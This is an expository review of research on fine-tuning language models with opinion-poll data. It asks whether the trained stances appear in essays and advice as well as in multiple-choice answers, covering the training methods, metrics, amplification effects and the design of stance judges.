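# Do Survey-Trained Language Models Write What They Were Trained to Choose? Transfer from Forced-Choice Answers to Essays and Advice

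## What would it mean for a survey-trained opinion to carry over?

Survey fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on people's answers to opinion polls. Most poll questions are forced-choice, meaning that respondents must pick one of the listed options. Trainers use these answers to shift the model's choices among the options, either toward those of the people polled or toward one side of an issue. Published experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the trained opinion also appears in the model's writing, such as an essay on school funding or advice to a voter.

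Researchers like surveys because somebody else has already written the questions, found the respondents and counted the answers, and much of the data is public and in a regular format. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, add that polls explicitly tie opinions to named groups, which pretraining text rarely does, and that pollsters calibrate their samples to represent a population. They suggest that survey designers could use the model to pilot a questionnaire or find out which groups to over-sample before they pay for interviews. They do not propose replacing the respondents. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how the state will vote on a ballot measure that has had little polling.

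All of these uses could work with listed options. But ordinary chatbot users seldom provide a list of options; they type a request and read the paragraphs that come back. So a developer who trains an assistant on polls to make it more representative, and then tests it with more poll questions, is testing a kind of answer that users rarely see.

### What a model outputs and what training changes

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. For example, "umbrella" might split into "um" and "brella". The probability of the whole word is then the probability of "um" times the probability of "brella" given that "um" came just before it. To write an essay, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this several hundred times.

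This makes forced-choice questions convenient. If a prompt gives the question with its options lettered A to D and ends with "Answer:", the model's response can be measured from the probabilities of four letters at a single position, and nobody has to read any text. An essay's stance, meaning the side it takes and how strongly, runs through the whole text, so somebody has to judge it.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a billion or more numbers that its developer set in an earlier and much larger round of training. Fine-tuning adjusts them on a small set of further examples. The trainer defines a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the target, and an algorithm changes the parameters in small steps that lower it. Carry-over is plausible because the same parameters produce both the letter after "Answer:" and the words of an essay. It isn't guaranteed, because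 the loss is computed only on the letters.

Three methods recur in the literature, and Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use all of them:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the trainer supplies a prompt together with the desired response, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that response. Pushed to its limit, this drives the probability of the target to one.
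- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People say which of two responses they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these verdicts to score responses. Training then raises the language model's expected score, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same trade-off between score and drift but skips the reward model. It fits the language model straight to the pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

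### Labels, sentences and shares

In *Looking to the Future, Public Sees an America in Decline* (2019), Pew Research Center asked respondents to imagine that they were deciding what the federal government should do to improve life for future generations, and to say how much priority they would give to increasing spending for education. Jo uses this question to illustrate the training data and lists the share of people who chose each option: "A top priority" (53.8%), "An important, but not a top priority" (34.0%), "A lower priority" (8.2%) and "Should not be done" (3.9%).

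One possible training target for this question is the answer label, the letter A. Training then raises the probability of a single token, which has no connection with education outside this question. Another possible target is the option sentence, the words of the option written out. Dierking and colleagues trained on option sentences. Each of their questions offers two courses of action, and for the models whose weights they could access, they added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and trained on the balance between the two totals. For their multiple-choice tests, they switched to the letters A and B. A description such as "trained on multiple-choice questions" covers both kinds of target, so it's easy to miss the difference. A model that has practised writing "defer to the leader's judgment" has at least practised words that could occur in an essay.

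A distribution over options fixes how much weight each option gets, but not whether a letter or a sentence stands for the option. Jo puts the weights on letters, as do Suh and colleagues, so the model should end up giving A a probability of about 0.54, B about 0.34, and so on. Suh and colleagues also describe two simpler substitutes. A trainer can give the most popular option all the weight, which discards the minority's answers, or can copy the question many times with answers in proportion, so that 54 of every hundred copies have the answer A and 34 have B. Copying gives roughly the same target as the distribution.

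Which side the targets favour across many questions matters at least as much. In one-sided training, every target favours the same side. Dierking and colleagues, for instance, used everyday decisions that set two ends of a cultural value against each other, such as individual choice and duty to the group, and drew all the targets for a given model from one end. Distribution matching trains a model to reproduce the shares of people polled who chose each answer, whichever side they favour. Training on each question's most popular answer falls between the two, because each target puts all its weight on one answer but the favoured side can change from question to question.

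A model that does very well under one of these aims can do poorly under the other. Jo's loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ P log Q, where P is an option's share in the poll and Q is the model's probability for it, summed over the options. A model that reproduces the poll's shares exactly has a loss of about 1.03, while one that puts 97% on "A top priority" and 1% on each of the other options has a loss of 2.14. If all the target weight is instead on "A top priority", as in one-sided training toward more spending, the second model has the lower loss, 0.03 against 0.62.

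Preference methods tend to produce lopsided answers even when the people behind the data disagree. Dierking and colleagues show that, at the ideal end point of RLHF, the odds of one response over another are their odds in the starting model multiplied by exp(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in reward and β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. With even starting odds and a reward gap of 0.1, the odds become about 2.7 to 1 when β is 10 and about 22,000 to 1 when β is 100. Training on data from a public that splits 54 to 46 can therefore produce a model that hardly ever expresses the minority view. When a model favours a side more strongly than its training data did, the effect is usually called amplification.

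Matching also depends on whose answers the model is meant to match. Pew found that 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called education spending a top priority (both figures include independents who lean toward the party), and the national figure of 54% describes neither party. Jo trained toward the overall figure, with no group in the prompt. Suh and colleagues named a group in each prompt, such as people living in the South, so that one model could give different distributions for different groups. A model that gives 66% for Democrats and 36% for Republicans on request has learned something about the two parties, but it's much less clear that it has acquired an opinion, or what it should write when the prompt names no group. Dierking and colleagues separately measure a model's default stance, which it takes when the prompt specifies no perspective, and its steerability, which is how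 well it expresses a perspective when told to.

### Five steps away from the training question

Suppose a trainer has fine-tuned a model on the education question and many others, and wants to know how far the effect reaches.

The smallest test of transfer is to ask the same question in other words, such as how important it is for Washington to put more money into schools and colleges. The options are also reversed, so that A stands for "Should not be done". If distribution matching has worked, the model should put about 54% of the probability on D. A model that had only learned to favour the letter A would answer against the spending. Dierking and colleagues guard against this by showing every question in both orders and averaging. Requiring exactly 53.8% would be too strict, because people's answers also shift with wording. Pew Research Center warns that question wording can introduce error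 or bias, and its survey of 2,524 respondents had a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points.

The next kind of transfer is to a new question on the same topic. Pew also asked how worried people were about the ability of public schools to provide a quality education in the future. 38% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans were very worried, a gap of 3 points compared with 30 on spending. To get this question right, a model matched to Democrats has to give nearly the Republican answer. A model that had learned a rule like "Democrats feel more strongly about schools" would get it wrong. For a model trained only to favor more spending, the worry question is a poor test, because a person can be worried about schools and still think that money won't help. A question closer to the trained opinion would be better, perhaps whether to raise a local tax for teachers' pay.

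On a new topic, it becomes difficult to say what the model has learned. Suppose a model trained one-sidedly toward education spending is asked about increasing military spending, which was a top priority for 23% of adults, 13% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans. Its support should rise if it learned something like "spend more public money" and fall if it learned "side with the Democrats". Support would also rise if the model had simply learned to choose whichever option says "top priority". With distribution matching, the poll result is the right answer, and the tester can measure how far the model is from it. One-sided training requires the tester to decide beforehand which answer on the new topic counts as the same side, because otherwise any movement can pass for success. Dierking and colleagues avoid much of this trouble because all the questions for one model concern a single value,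 and the new topics are areas of life, namely work and family, that they left out of training. Suh and colleagues test on poll topics absent from their training data and on a survey by a different institution, the General Social Survey.

The model can also be asked a question without answer options, such as "What do you think about federal spending on education?", so that it has to reply in its own words. Jo put questions of this kind about the death penalty and universal healthcare to a survey-trained model and sampled 100 responses to each. Dierking and colleagues removed the options from questions that they had kept out of training. Format transfer occurs when the trained stance appears in these free-form answers, a kind of response that the training never contained. After one-sided training in favor of more spending, the model's text should argue for more spending, and do so more firmly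 than it did before the training.

Distribution matching gives no such criterion. A hundred replies could split the way the respondents did, with 54 calling education a top priority and four opposing the spending. Or each reply could describe the division of opinion without taking a side. Both are faithful to the poll in some sense, and the percentages alone don't determine which is right.

The longest step is to a request that only implies the issue. A user writes that her town has received a one-off federal grant with few conditions, that the council wants suggestions from residents, and that she would like help drafting hers. She hasn't mentioned education or asked for anyone's opinion. If the trained stance carries over, the model's drafts will mention schools more often, or nearer the top of the list, than they did before the training. Pew did not ask people how they would advise a neighbour,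 so the only way to measure the effect is to compare drafts from before and after the training, and it takes many drafts to detect a difference.

Whether this transfer counts as success depends on who is judging. A polling firm that wanted a synthetic respondent, a model that answers questionnaires in place of a person, would consider a tilt in the resident's letter a defect. A developer who had fine-tuned an assistant to speak for a particular community might have wanted that tilt, but the resident, who only asked for help with a letter, might not.

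## How are models trained on survey answers, and how well do they answer new survey questions?

In survey fine-tuning, the prompt names a group and stops just before the answer label. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 66 countries in its 2017–2022 round. One prompt asks how someone from Andorra would answer "How interested would you say you are in politics?", lists four options lettered A to D, and ends with an unfinished sentence for a letter to complete. Suh and colleagues give the group as an earlier survey answer. Their prompt shows a question about which part of the United States the respondent lives in, answered "South", followed by the new question and an instruction to keep the previous answer in mind.

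The training target is the share of the group that chose each option. Suh and colleagues compute it by adding up the Pew survey weights of the group members who chose that option and dividing by the group's total weight.

Both teams train the model to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the respondents' shares and Q is the model's probabilities. This equals Jo's cross-entropy minus a quantity that depends only on the respondents, so lowering one lowers the other by the same amount. Each training step pushes the score behind a letter's probability down in proportion to Q − P, or up if the difference is negative, and the push disappears when Q equals P. Both teams use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

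### One question before and after training

The Andorran shares below are real, rounded to two decimals. The model's probabilities are invented for the example.

| Option | Andorran respondents | Model before training | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Very interested | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B. Somewhat interested | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| C. Not very interested | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
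| D. Not at all interested | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Training lowers the cross-entropy from 0.15 × 0.36 + 0.29 × 1.90 + 0.28 × 2.30 + 0.28 × 3.00, or about 2.09, to about 1.37. The lowest possible value is 1.36, which the model would reach if it matched the Andorran shares exactly, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence falls from 0.73 to about 0.01.

Cross-entropy does not depend on the order of the options. If a model wrongly moves a tenth of its probability from "very interested" to "somewhat interested", that is a smaller mistake than moving it to "not at all interested", and the Wasserstein distance reflects this. It compares running totals of the shares, added from the top of the scale down. The respondents' totals after the first three options are 0.15, 0.44 and 0.72, and the untrained model's are 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. The gaps are 0.55, 0.41 and 0.23, so the model's answers would have to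 move an average of 1.19 steps along the scale, the sum of the gaps, to match the Andorrans'. Dividing by three, the most steps any answer could be off, gives a distance of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, the gaps are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.06, and the distance is 0.06.

A model that gave every option 0.25 would also score 0.06 here, because Andorrans split almost evenly. A model can therefore get a small distance without knowing anything about the group, and Suh and colleagues report two reference points beside their results. One is the distance of a uniform guess. The other is the distance between the real respondents and a random resample of them. This serves as a floor, since even a second poll of similar people would not reproduce the first exactly.

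### New surveys and new groups

Suh and colleagues built a training set, SubPOP, from Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing panel that answers about twenty surveys a year. SubPOP contains 3,229 questions and the answers of 22 groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion, for a total of about 70,000 question-group pairs. They ran two tests, one on OpinionQA, an existing set of about 500 contentious questions from other surveys of the same panel, and one on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago runs with its own sample and methods.

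They fine-tuned four models that had no chat training and compared each with the same model before fine-tuning, using the same kind of prompt. The figures are Wasserstein distances averaged over questions and groups.

| Model | OpinionQA, prompt only | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, prompt only | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
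| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Human floor | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

Suh and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduces the distance by 32–46% on OpinionQA and 39–42% on the General Social Survey. The averages in the table give only 32–40% for OpinionQA. The General Social Survey range is correct for the prompts shown here, but Mistral-7B did better on that survey with a prompt that included five worked examples (0.175), and compared with that prompt the reduction is 34%. Either way, the reduction is large and also appears on a different pollster's survey. The best fine-tuned distance on OpinionQA is still three times the human floor.

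The improvement varied by topic. For Llama-2-7B, the distance on a survey about trust in science fell from 0.159 to 0.053, while on a survey about guns it fell only from 0.191 to 0.145. More training data helped, but with diminishing returns, since a random quarter of SubPOP gave the three smaller models 72–78% of the improvement they got from all of it.

The form of the training data also affected accuracy. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on only the most popular answer to each question, its distance from people's answers on OpinionQA was 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 it had without survey training. Training on 100 copies of each question, with answers in proportion to their popularity, reduced the distance to 0.107, about the same as training directly on the share of people who chose each answer.

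Suh and colleagues tested the trained model on groups that were absent from training. Training Llama-2-7B closed an average of 46.7% of the gap between the prompted model and the human floor for the 22 trained groups and 43.1% for the new ones. SubPOP has no age groups, for example, yet the distance for 18-to-29-year-olds fell from 0.185 to 0.096. The distance fell less for some small groups, such as Orthodox Christians, for whom it went from 0.221 to 0.180.

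Suh and colleagues tested whether these gains came from a general shift toward the average American's answers, regardless of which group the prompt named. They prompted the model with one group's name and compared its answers with another group's. Among real respondents, people's answers differ more the further apart they are in education. The fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, although it was trained on only two of them, while the model before fine-tuning did not.

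All of these figures come from the probabilities of answer letters, and one comparison suggests caution in extending them to chat. Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta tuned for conversation, started with a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than guessing uniformly, because it put most of its probability on a single letter. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to 0.109, nearly level with the non-chat version, but on the General Social Survey the chat model reached only 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the non-chat version.

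### New countries are easier than new questions

Cao and colleagues distinguished between generalizing to new countries and generalizing to new questions. They trained on 150 questions from 46 countries, then tested on eight African and eleven middle-income countries, using both the training questions and questions from a later part of the questionnaire. They scored seven models by the Wasserstein distance and by a similarity score, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, that equals 1 when two distributions are identical.

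For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average similarity over all the tests rose from 0.613 to 0.823. Similarity was 0.886 for trained questions in new countries and 0.781 for new questions. Cao and colleagues say that new questions were harder for all models. Both measures show this for the four models in the Llama line. For the three from the Qwen family, the Wasserstein distance shows it, but the similarity score mostly doesn't.

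Novelty only partly explains the lower scores on the later questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already scored about 0.07 lower on them in similarity before any training. Training raised the similarity score by about 0.23 on the trained questions and about 0.20 on the later ones, so most of the improvement carried over.

It is less clear what transferred. As a control, Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 0.786, so about four-fifths of its improvement did not depend on naming the right country. Much of what it learned must apply almost everywhere, such as how people tend to distribute their answers over a four-point scale. Before training, its answers matched people's poorly, as the Llama-2 chat model's did, so almost any reasonable distribution would have been an improvement. The remaining fifth seems to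 reflect the country, but the models' answers still varied less between countries than people's did.

The training also improved results on a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. On one set of ten countries, the same model's similarity rose from 0.617 to 0.767, and it picked the most popular answer 56% of the time, up from 47%. Cao and colleagues score only the first token of the answer. They say their models are useful only for predicting a population's answers to a survey question, and that their study can't show whether the training makes a general-purpose assistant less biased.

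### When the training data mix two groups

Ordinary training data are messier than these surveys because they don't identify who holds each opinion, and some groups contribute more than others. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by controlling the mixture of opinions. To compare parties, they kept 200 OpinionQA questions on which the most popular Democratic and Republican answers fell on opposite sides of the middle of the scale. They selected 156 questions the same way to compare college graduates with people who had at most a high-school education, and 104 to compare evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

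Liu and colleagues trained on half of the questions, which they call covered, using 25 reworded versions of each. They held out the other half, which they call uncovered. They built eleven corpora in which a proportion p of the examples had the first group's answer and the rest had the second group's, with p going from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The prompts did not mention either group.

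Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained on each corpus along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt, here eight, and makes those with above-average reward more likely. Answers that chose the target option received the reward. Every stage before the last used an evenly mixed corpus, so that differences in results would come mainly from the last stage.

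To score a model, Liu and colleagues take its most probable option on each question and count the matches with each group's most popular answer, n₁ and n₂. The agreement score is

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

which leaves out questions where the model's choice matches neither group. The amplification score is the amount by which agreement overshoots the mixture:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p if p > 0.5, and p − Agr(p) if p < 0.5.

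Suppose that 70% of the training answers are Democratic and that, on 100 questions, the model sides with the Democrats on 84, with the Republicans on 14 and with neither on 2. Agreement is 84/98, or 0.86, and amplification is 0.86 − 0.70 = 0.16, which Liu and colleagues would write as 16 points.

Averaged over the mixtures, amplification on covered questions was positive for 44 of the 45 combinations of model, training path and group comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B in the party comparison, amplification was 13.8 points after supervised fine-tuning alone, 17.9 after adding DPO, 11.4 after adding GRPO instead, and 0.2 after adding DPO and then GRPO.

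Part of this amplification comes from the scoring. A model that matched the mixture perfectly at p = 0.7 would give the Democratic answer to each covered question a probability of about 0.7. Because the agreement score counts only the most probable option, the model would be scored as giving the Democratic answer nearly every time, and amplification would be close to 30 points. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full distributions, comparing the model's distance from each group's real survey answers. Amplification shrank on every path, most of all for supervised fine-tuning alone, but remained positive on average. This check isn't decisive either, because the two groups' real distributions are often close together. On a question with two options, any model that leans further than the Democrats do gets the maximum score, no matter how much further it leans.

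The models' confidence is better evidence of a real distortion. Liu and colleagues measure it from 0, when the probability is spread evenly over the options, to 1, when it is all on one option. With an evenly mixed corpus, models trained only with supervised fine-tuning had a confidence below 0.25, which is consistent with data that disagree. After supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO and then GRPO, confidence was over 0.9, so the models were nearly certain about questions on which their training data were evenly split. This training sequence also had the least amplification. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO raises a model's confidence so much that its eight sampled answers are usually the same, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. If so, amplification was low because the GRPO stage hardly changed the model.

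The results were similar when they tried to undo a trained preference. They started from eleven Llama-3.1-8B models with Democratic agreement ranging from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each further on every mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced corpus brought all eleven back to an even split. DPO on a balanced corpus left the models' agreement close to its starting level. With DPO and then GRPO, four of the eleven did not reach an even split under any mixture.

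### What carries over to uncovered questions

On questions the corpus didn't cover, the models also moved toward the majority group, but less than on covered questions. Agreement rose with p between about 0.3 and 0.7 and then flattened, so a corpus with 90% Democratic answers had about the same effect as one with 70%. Averaged over the eleven corpora, the mixture was 27 points from an even split. The models' agreement was 30–37 points from even on covered questions, depending on the model and the groups, and 9–26 points on uncovered ones. Education transferred worst, at 9–14 points. One possible reason is that party predicts a person's other opinions better than education does, though the experiment doesn't test that.

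Liu and colleagues also trained versions that write before they choose. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote 60 to 120 words of first-person reasoning in support of each target answer, and the models learned to produce such reasoning followed by the option number. On covered questions, agreement stayed close to p, so amplification largely disappeared. On uncovered questions, the models still shifted toward the corpus majority, but more weakly than when they answered directly. Their confidence in the final option was close to 1 whatever the mixture. These results imply that the models reflected the mixture by taking firm Democratic positions on some questions and firm Republican positions on others, rather than by being undecided on each. Although this experiment trains on prose about opinions, Liu and colleagues score only the option number, not the reasoning that precedes it.

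Their last experiment tests whether a model can pass on a preference through training data that contains no opinions. They chose pairs of trained Llama-3.1-8B models, one leaning toward each group, and had both answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets of exercises: filling blanks in sentences, multiple-choice exam questions, and school mathematics problems with written-out solutions. They then trained a smaller "student" model on each model's answers. If the students picked up their teachers' leanings, the two students in a pair should differ in agreement.

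The students showed a small part of the difference between their teachers. The teachers differed by 62.8 points on covered questions and 29.2 on uncovered ones, while their students differed by 1.0 to 5.6 points on average, depending on the student model and the question set. One point is one answer in a hundred. Liu and colleagues found positive gaps however they grouped the results, and each average covers 45 pairs of students, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. The test was again multiple choice.

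### A simulated citizens' assembly

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues used similar training for a different purpose, to replace a model's own preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a body of randomly selected people who deliberate on public questions. They simulated the assembly by having language models play citizens with profiles drawn from US Census data and answer questions about which of several outcomes is preferable. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the distribution of answers. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its score for "utility maximization", or how far it acts on its preferences in open-ended settings, fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They take this to show that the model still largely uses its preferences after the training. This is the only result among the four studies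 that aims to measure more than choices from a list of options, but it concerns whether a model follows its preferences and doesn't rate the stance of an essay or a piece of advice.

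## How can one tell whether a trained stance appears in what a model writes?

Almost all the results so far come from the letters that models choose on forced-choice questions. Comparing a survey-trained model's essay with the side it picks from a list is an unreliable way to tell whether the trained stance appears in its writing, because chat models with no survey training often pick one side from a list and then argue for the other.

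### Choices and prose disagree before any survey training

The disagreement can arise within a single reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models 414 Pew questions about public issues, with lettered options. They recorded which letter had the highest probability at the start of the reply, much as Cao and colleagues do, then let the model finish and recorded which option the full reply picked. The two answers differed 66.2% of the time for Llama-2-7B-chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. One question asked how much the model worries about being the victim of a terrorist attack. Among the letters, C ("Worry a lot") had the highest probability, but the reply opened with "Sure!" and then picked A ("Worry a little"). When a reply is likely to open with a word like "Sure", the letters share the leftover probability, and their ranking needn't match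 the option the model names a few words later. Refusals caused many of the other mismatches, and the 7-billion-parameter model refused about half the time.

Removing the options changes the answers again. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B on the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The quiz has four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and none is neutral. The models saw each proposition in ten prompts that gave the options and ten that instead asked for a blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast contribution with a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when choosing but mostly disagreed when writing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition.

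The one-way pattern looks more like a habit of agreeing with statements in a quiz and objecting to them in an opinion piece. If the models' prose showed opinions that the quiz had hidden, one would expect switches in both directions. Röttger and colleagues report that the models leaned further right and more libertarian in prose. But if every switch runs from agreeing to disagreeing, the direction of the lean depends on how the test's designers happened to word the propositions on which the models switched.

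Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, compared models' survey answers with their steerability, meaning how easily they could be prompted to write in support of a given stance. Seven models wrote short statements in the voice of a persona, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending, and GPT-4 judged which of two opposing stances each statement supported. A model was easier to steer toward the stance it picked on the matching survey question 51.5% of the time, which is about chance, and its survey answers accounted for less than 2% of the variation in steerability. This is weaker evidence of a gap between choosing and writing than the 51.5% suggests, because a model's steerability toward a stance is different from the stance it takes by default. The models also took the assigned side in an average of 76–93%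 of statements, depending on the type of persona, which left little variation to predict.

The gap has not closed in newer models, although they follow formatting instructions better than the 2023 models tested in these three studies. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters as multiple choice, as agreement scales and without options. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy, a boy is afraid of failing it, and the question is who is bad at maths. Gemma-3-12B picked "Undetermined" from the list but wrote "The boy" when given no options. Llama-3.1-8B picked "The girl" and then wrote "Neither of them". Over 360 such questions, Mistral-7B was the most biased model on multiple choice and the least biased in free text.

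Merzlyakova and colleagues also compared the models with American respondents on 158 gender-related Pew questions. Mistral was closest to the respondents on multiple choice and furthest from them on agreement scales, while Gemma showed the reverse. But by a measure that ignores the order of the options, Gemma and Llama were about as far from the respondents in free text as on multiple choice.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) made a wider comparison, using 35 model configurations and 5,144 situations that call for a decision. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own answer. Software then inferred how strongly each set of outputs favoured the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and benevolence. For the 17 configurations with complete data, the researchers compared the resulting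 value rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers.

Some of that drop is probably measurement error. Ratings and choices concern the same ready-made responses, so if the software misreads a response, the mistake enters both rankings and makes them look more alike. Its mistakes on free answers are separate. The main scoring software also found no value in almost half of the free answers, and Chetvergov and colleagues decline to say whether any model's ratings and prose share one value profile.

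They did find one strong link between writing and choosing. When they later offered a model its own written answer alongside the ready-made responses, all 17 configurations with adequate data preferred their own. This may be because the list had left out the response the model would have given, or because models favour text that resembles their own output, whatever its content.

A survey-trained model's essays may have matched its choices before training, or they may have moved toward the trained side and still contradict its choices. A useful test therefore measures how the model's prose changed and compares that with how other kinds of training would have changed it.

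### Designing the test

Suppose a trainer fine-tunes a model one-sidedly toward more spending on education. As in the free-form test by Dierking and colleagues, the prompts shouldn't name the answer options, because the model could copy an option such as "A top priority" from the prompt. If the prompts state a proposition, half of them should state its opposite, so that a tendency to object to any stated proposition cancels out.

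A test also needs several wordings of each prompt. With the options listed, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when Röttger and colleagues asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". When it answered in prose, it agreed under one wording and disagreed under another on 13 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 10. Some prompts should demand a clear stance, and others should leave the model free to avoid one. Demanding a stance produces more texts that a judge can score, but ordinary users rarely do so.

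The trainer also needs a reliable measure of the model's choices to see how much of the trained change reaches the prose. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting a survey answer from a model that is simulating a given person. They reversed the options, swapped full wordings for letters, and used kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well the answers agreed across these displays. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 when answers came from first-token probabilities, 0.74 when software restricted output to the listed options, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then sorted its own text into an option. A change in letter probabilities under a single display is therefore a poor baseline for measuring transfer to prose.

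#### Judging the texts

Researchers sample many texts per prompt from each model, using the same settings, and pass them to a stance judge. The judge should not know which model wrote a text, and it's safer to use one from a different family than the model under test, because language models tend to favour their own output. Liu, Diab and Fried left GPT-4 out of their generating models for this reason.

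A judge needs testing before anyone relies on it. Wang and colleagues first tried string matching to sort chat models' written answers into survey options, and it was right 55% of the time. Mistral-7B was right 35% of the time with no examples and 72% with four. Its accuracy rose to 96% after fine-tuning on 80 hand-labelled replies and to 99% after fine-tuning on about 1,000.

Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, used a language model to sort free text into the Political Compass options. Their judge was noticeably less accurate than others that researchers have checked against human labels:

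| Study | Judge | What the judge decides | Result of the check against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-4 | Agrees, disagrees or neither | 99% and 100% right on 100 texts from each of two models |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Which survey option, or a refusal | 99% right on labelled replies kept out of its training |
| Liu, Diab and Fried | GPT-4 | Which of two opposing stances | F1 of 96.3% and kappa of 0.81 on 1,200 statements |
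| Wright and colleagues | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Which Political Compass option | 87% right on a labelled test set |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | FULCRA, a value classifier | Which of ten values the text expresses | F1 of 81% on 91 texts |

F1 combines the share of true cases that a judge catches with the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. High accuracy can mislead when most texts fall into one category. People marked 79% of the texts in Röttger and colleagues' labelled sample as disagreeing, so a judge that always answered "disagrees" would have had 79% accuracy, though GPT-4 did far better.

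The task also limits how good a judge can be, because a tester can measure a judge against human labels only where people largely agree. Annotators for Röttger and colleagues agreed almost perfectly on whether a text was for or against a proposition, with a kappa of 0.93. Three annotators for Chetvergov and colleagues agreed much less on which values 200 texts expressed, with a kappa of 0.42.

#### Counting the texts that take no side

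Some texts have no stance to score. Röttger and colleagues looked at 100 replies in which models had failed to pick a quiz option. The models stressed that an AI can't have opinions in 95% of the replies, but they still argued both sides in 63% and one side in 22%. They refused in only 6%. Merzlyakova and colleagues' judge put refusals, remarks that the question was ambiguous, non-committal answers and occasional off-topic replies into a single "unknown" category, so they warn that lower measured bias in free text may not mean the models are less biased.

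An invented example shows how much a change in the number of texts that take no side can distort a result. Before training, 40 of 100 texts favour more education spending, 40 oppose it and 20 take no side. After training, 40 favour it, 10 oppose it and 50 take no side. Among texts that take a side, support has risen from 50% to 80%, although the model argues for more spending only as often as before. The average on a seven-point scale would also rise if every text that takes no side were scored 4.

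The tester should report separate counts for refusals, for texts that balance both sides, and for malformed text, which after survey training might be a single letter. An assistant's trained neutrality can hide a stance completely, and no counting rule will recover it. Discarding bad output before counting is also risky, because fine-tuning may change how much of it a model produces. Liu, Diab and Fried filtered out very short or incomplete statements, which does little harm when every model produces a similar number of them.

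#### Comparing the model with others

Fine-tuning can change a model's prose in ways unrelated to the opinion in the training data, such as making answers shorter, blunter, or more likely to agree with the prompt. Training a second model toward the opposite opinion helps separate these effects from a change in stance, because they should appear in both models while the stance should move in opposite directions.

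Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used direct preference optimization to train two copies each of Phi-3.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one to prefer left-wing answers and the other to prefer right-wing ones. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos and asked whether the model agreed with each. Listing the two answers in both orders gave 20,000 examples. Because the statements were evenly split, agreement was the preferred answer in half of each copy's examples, so a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing.

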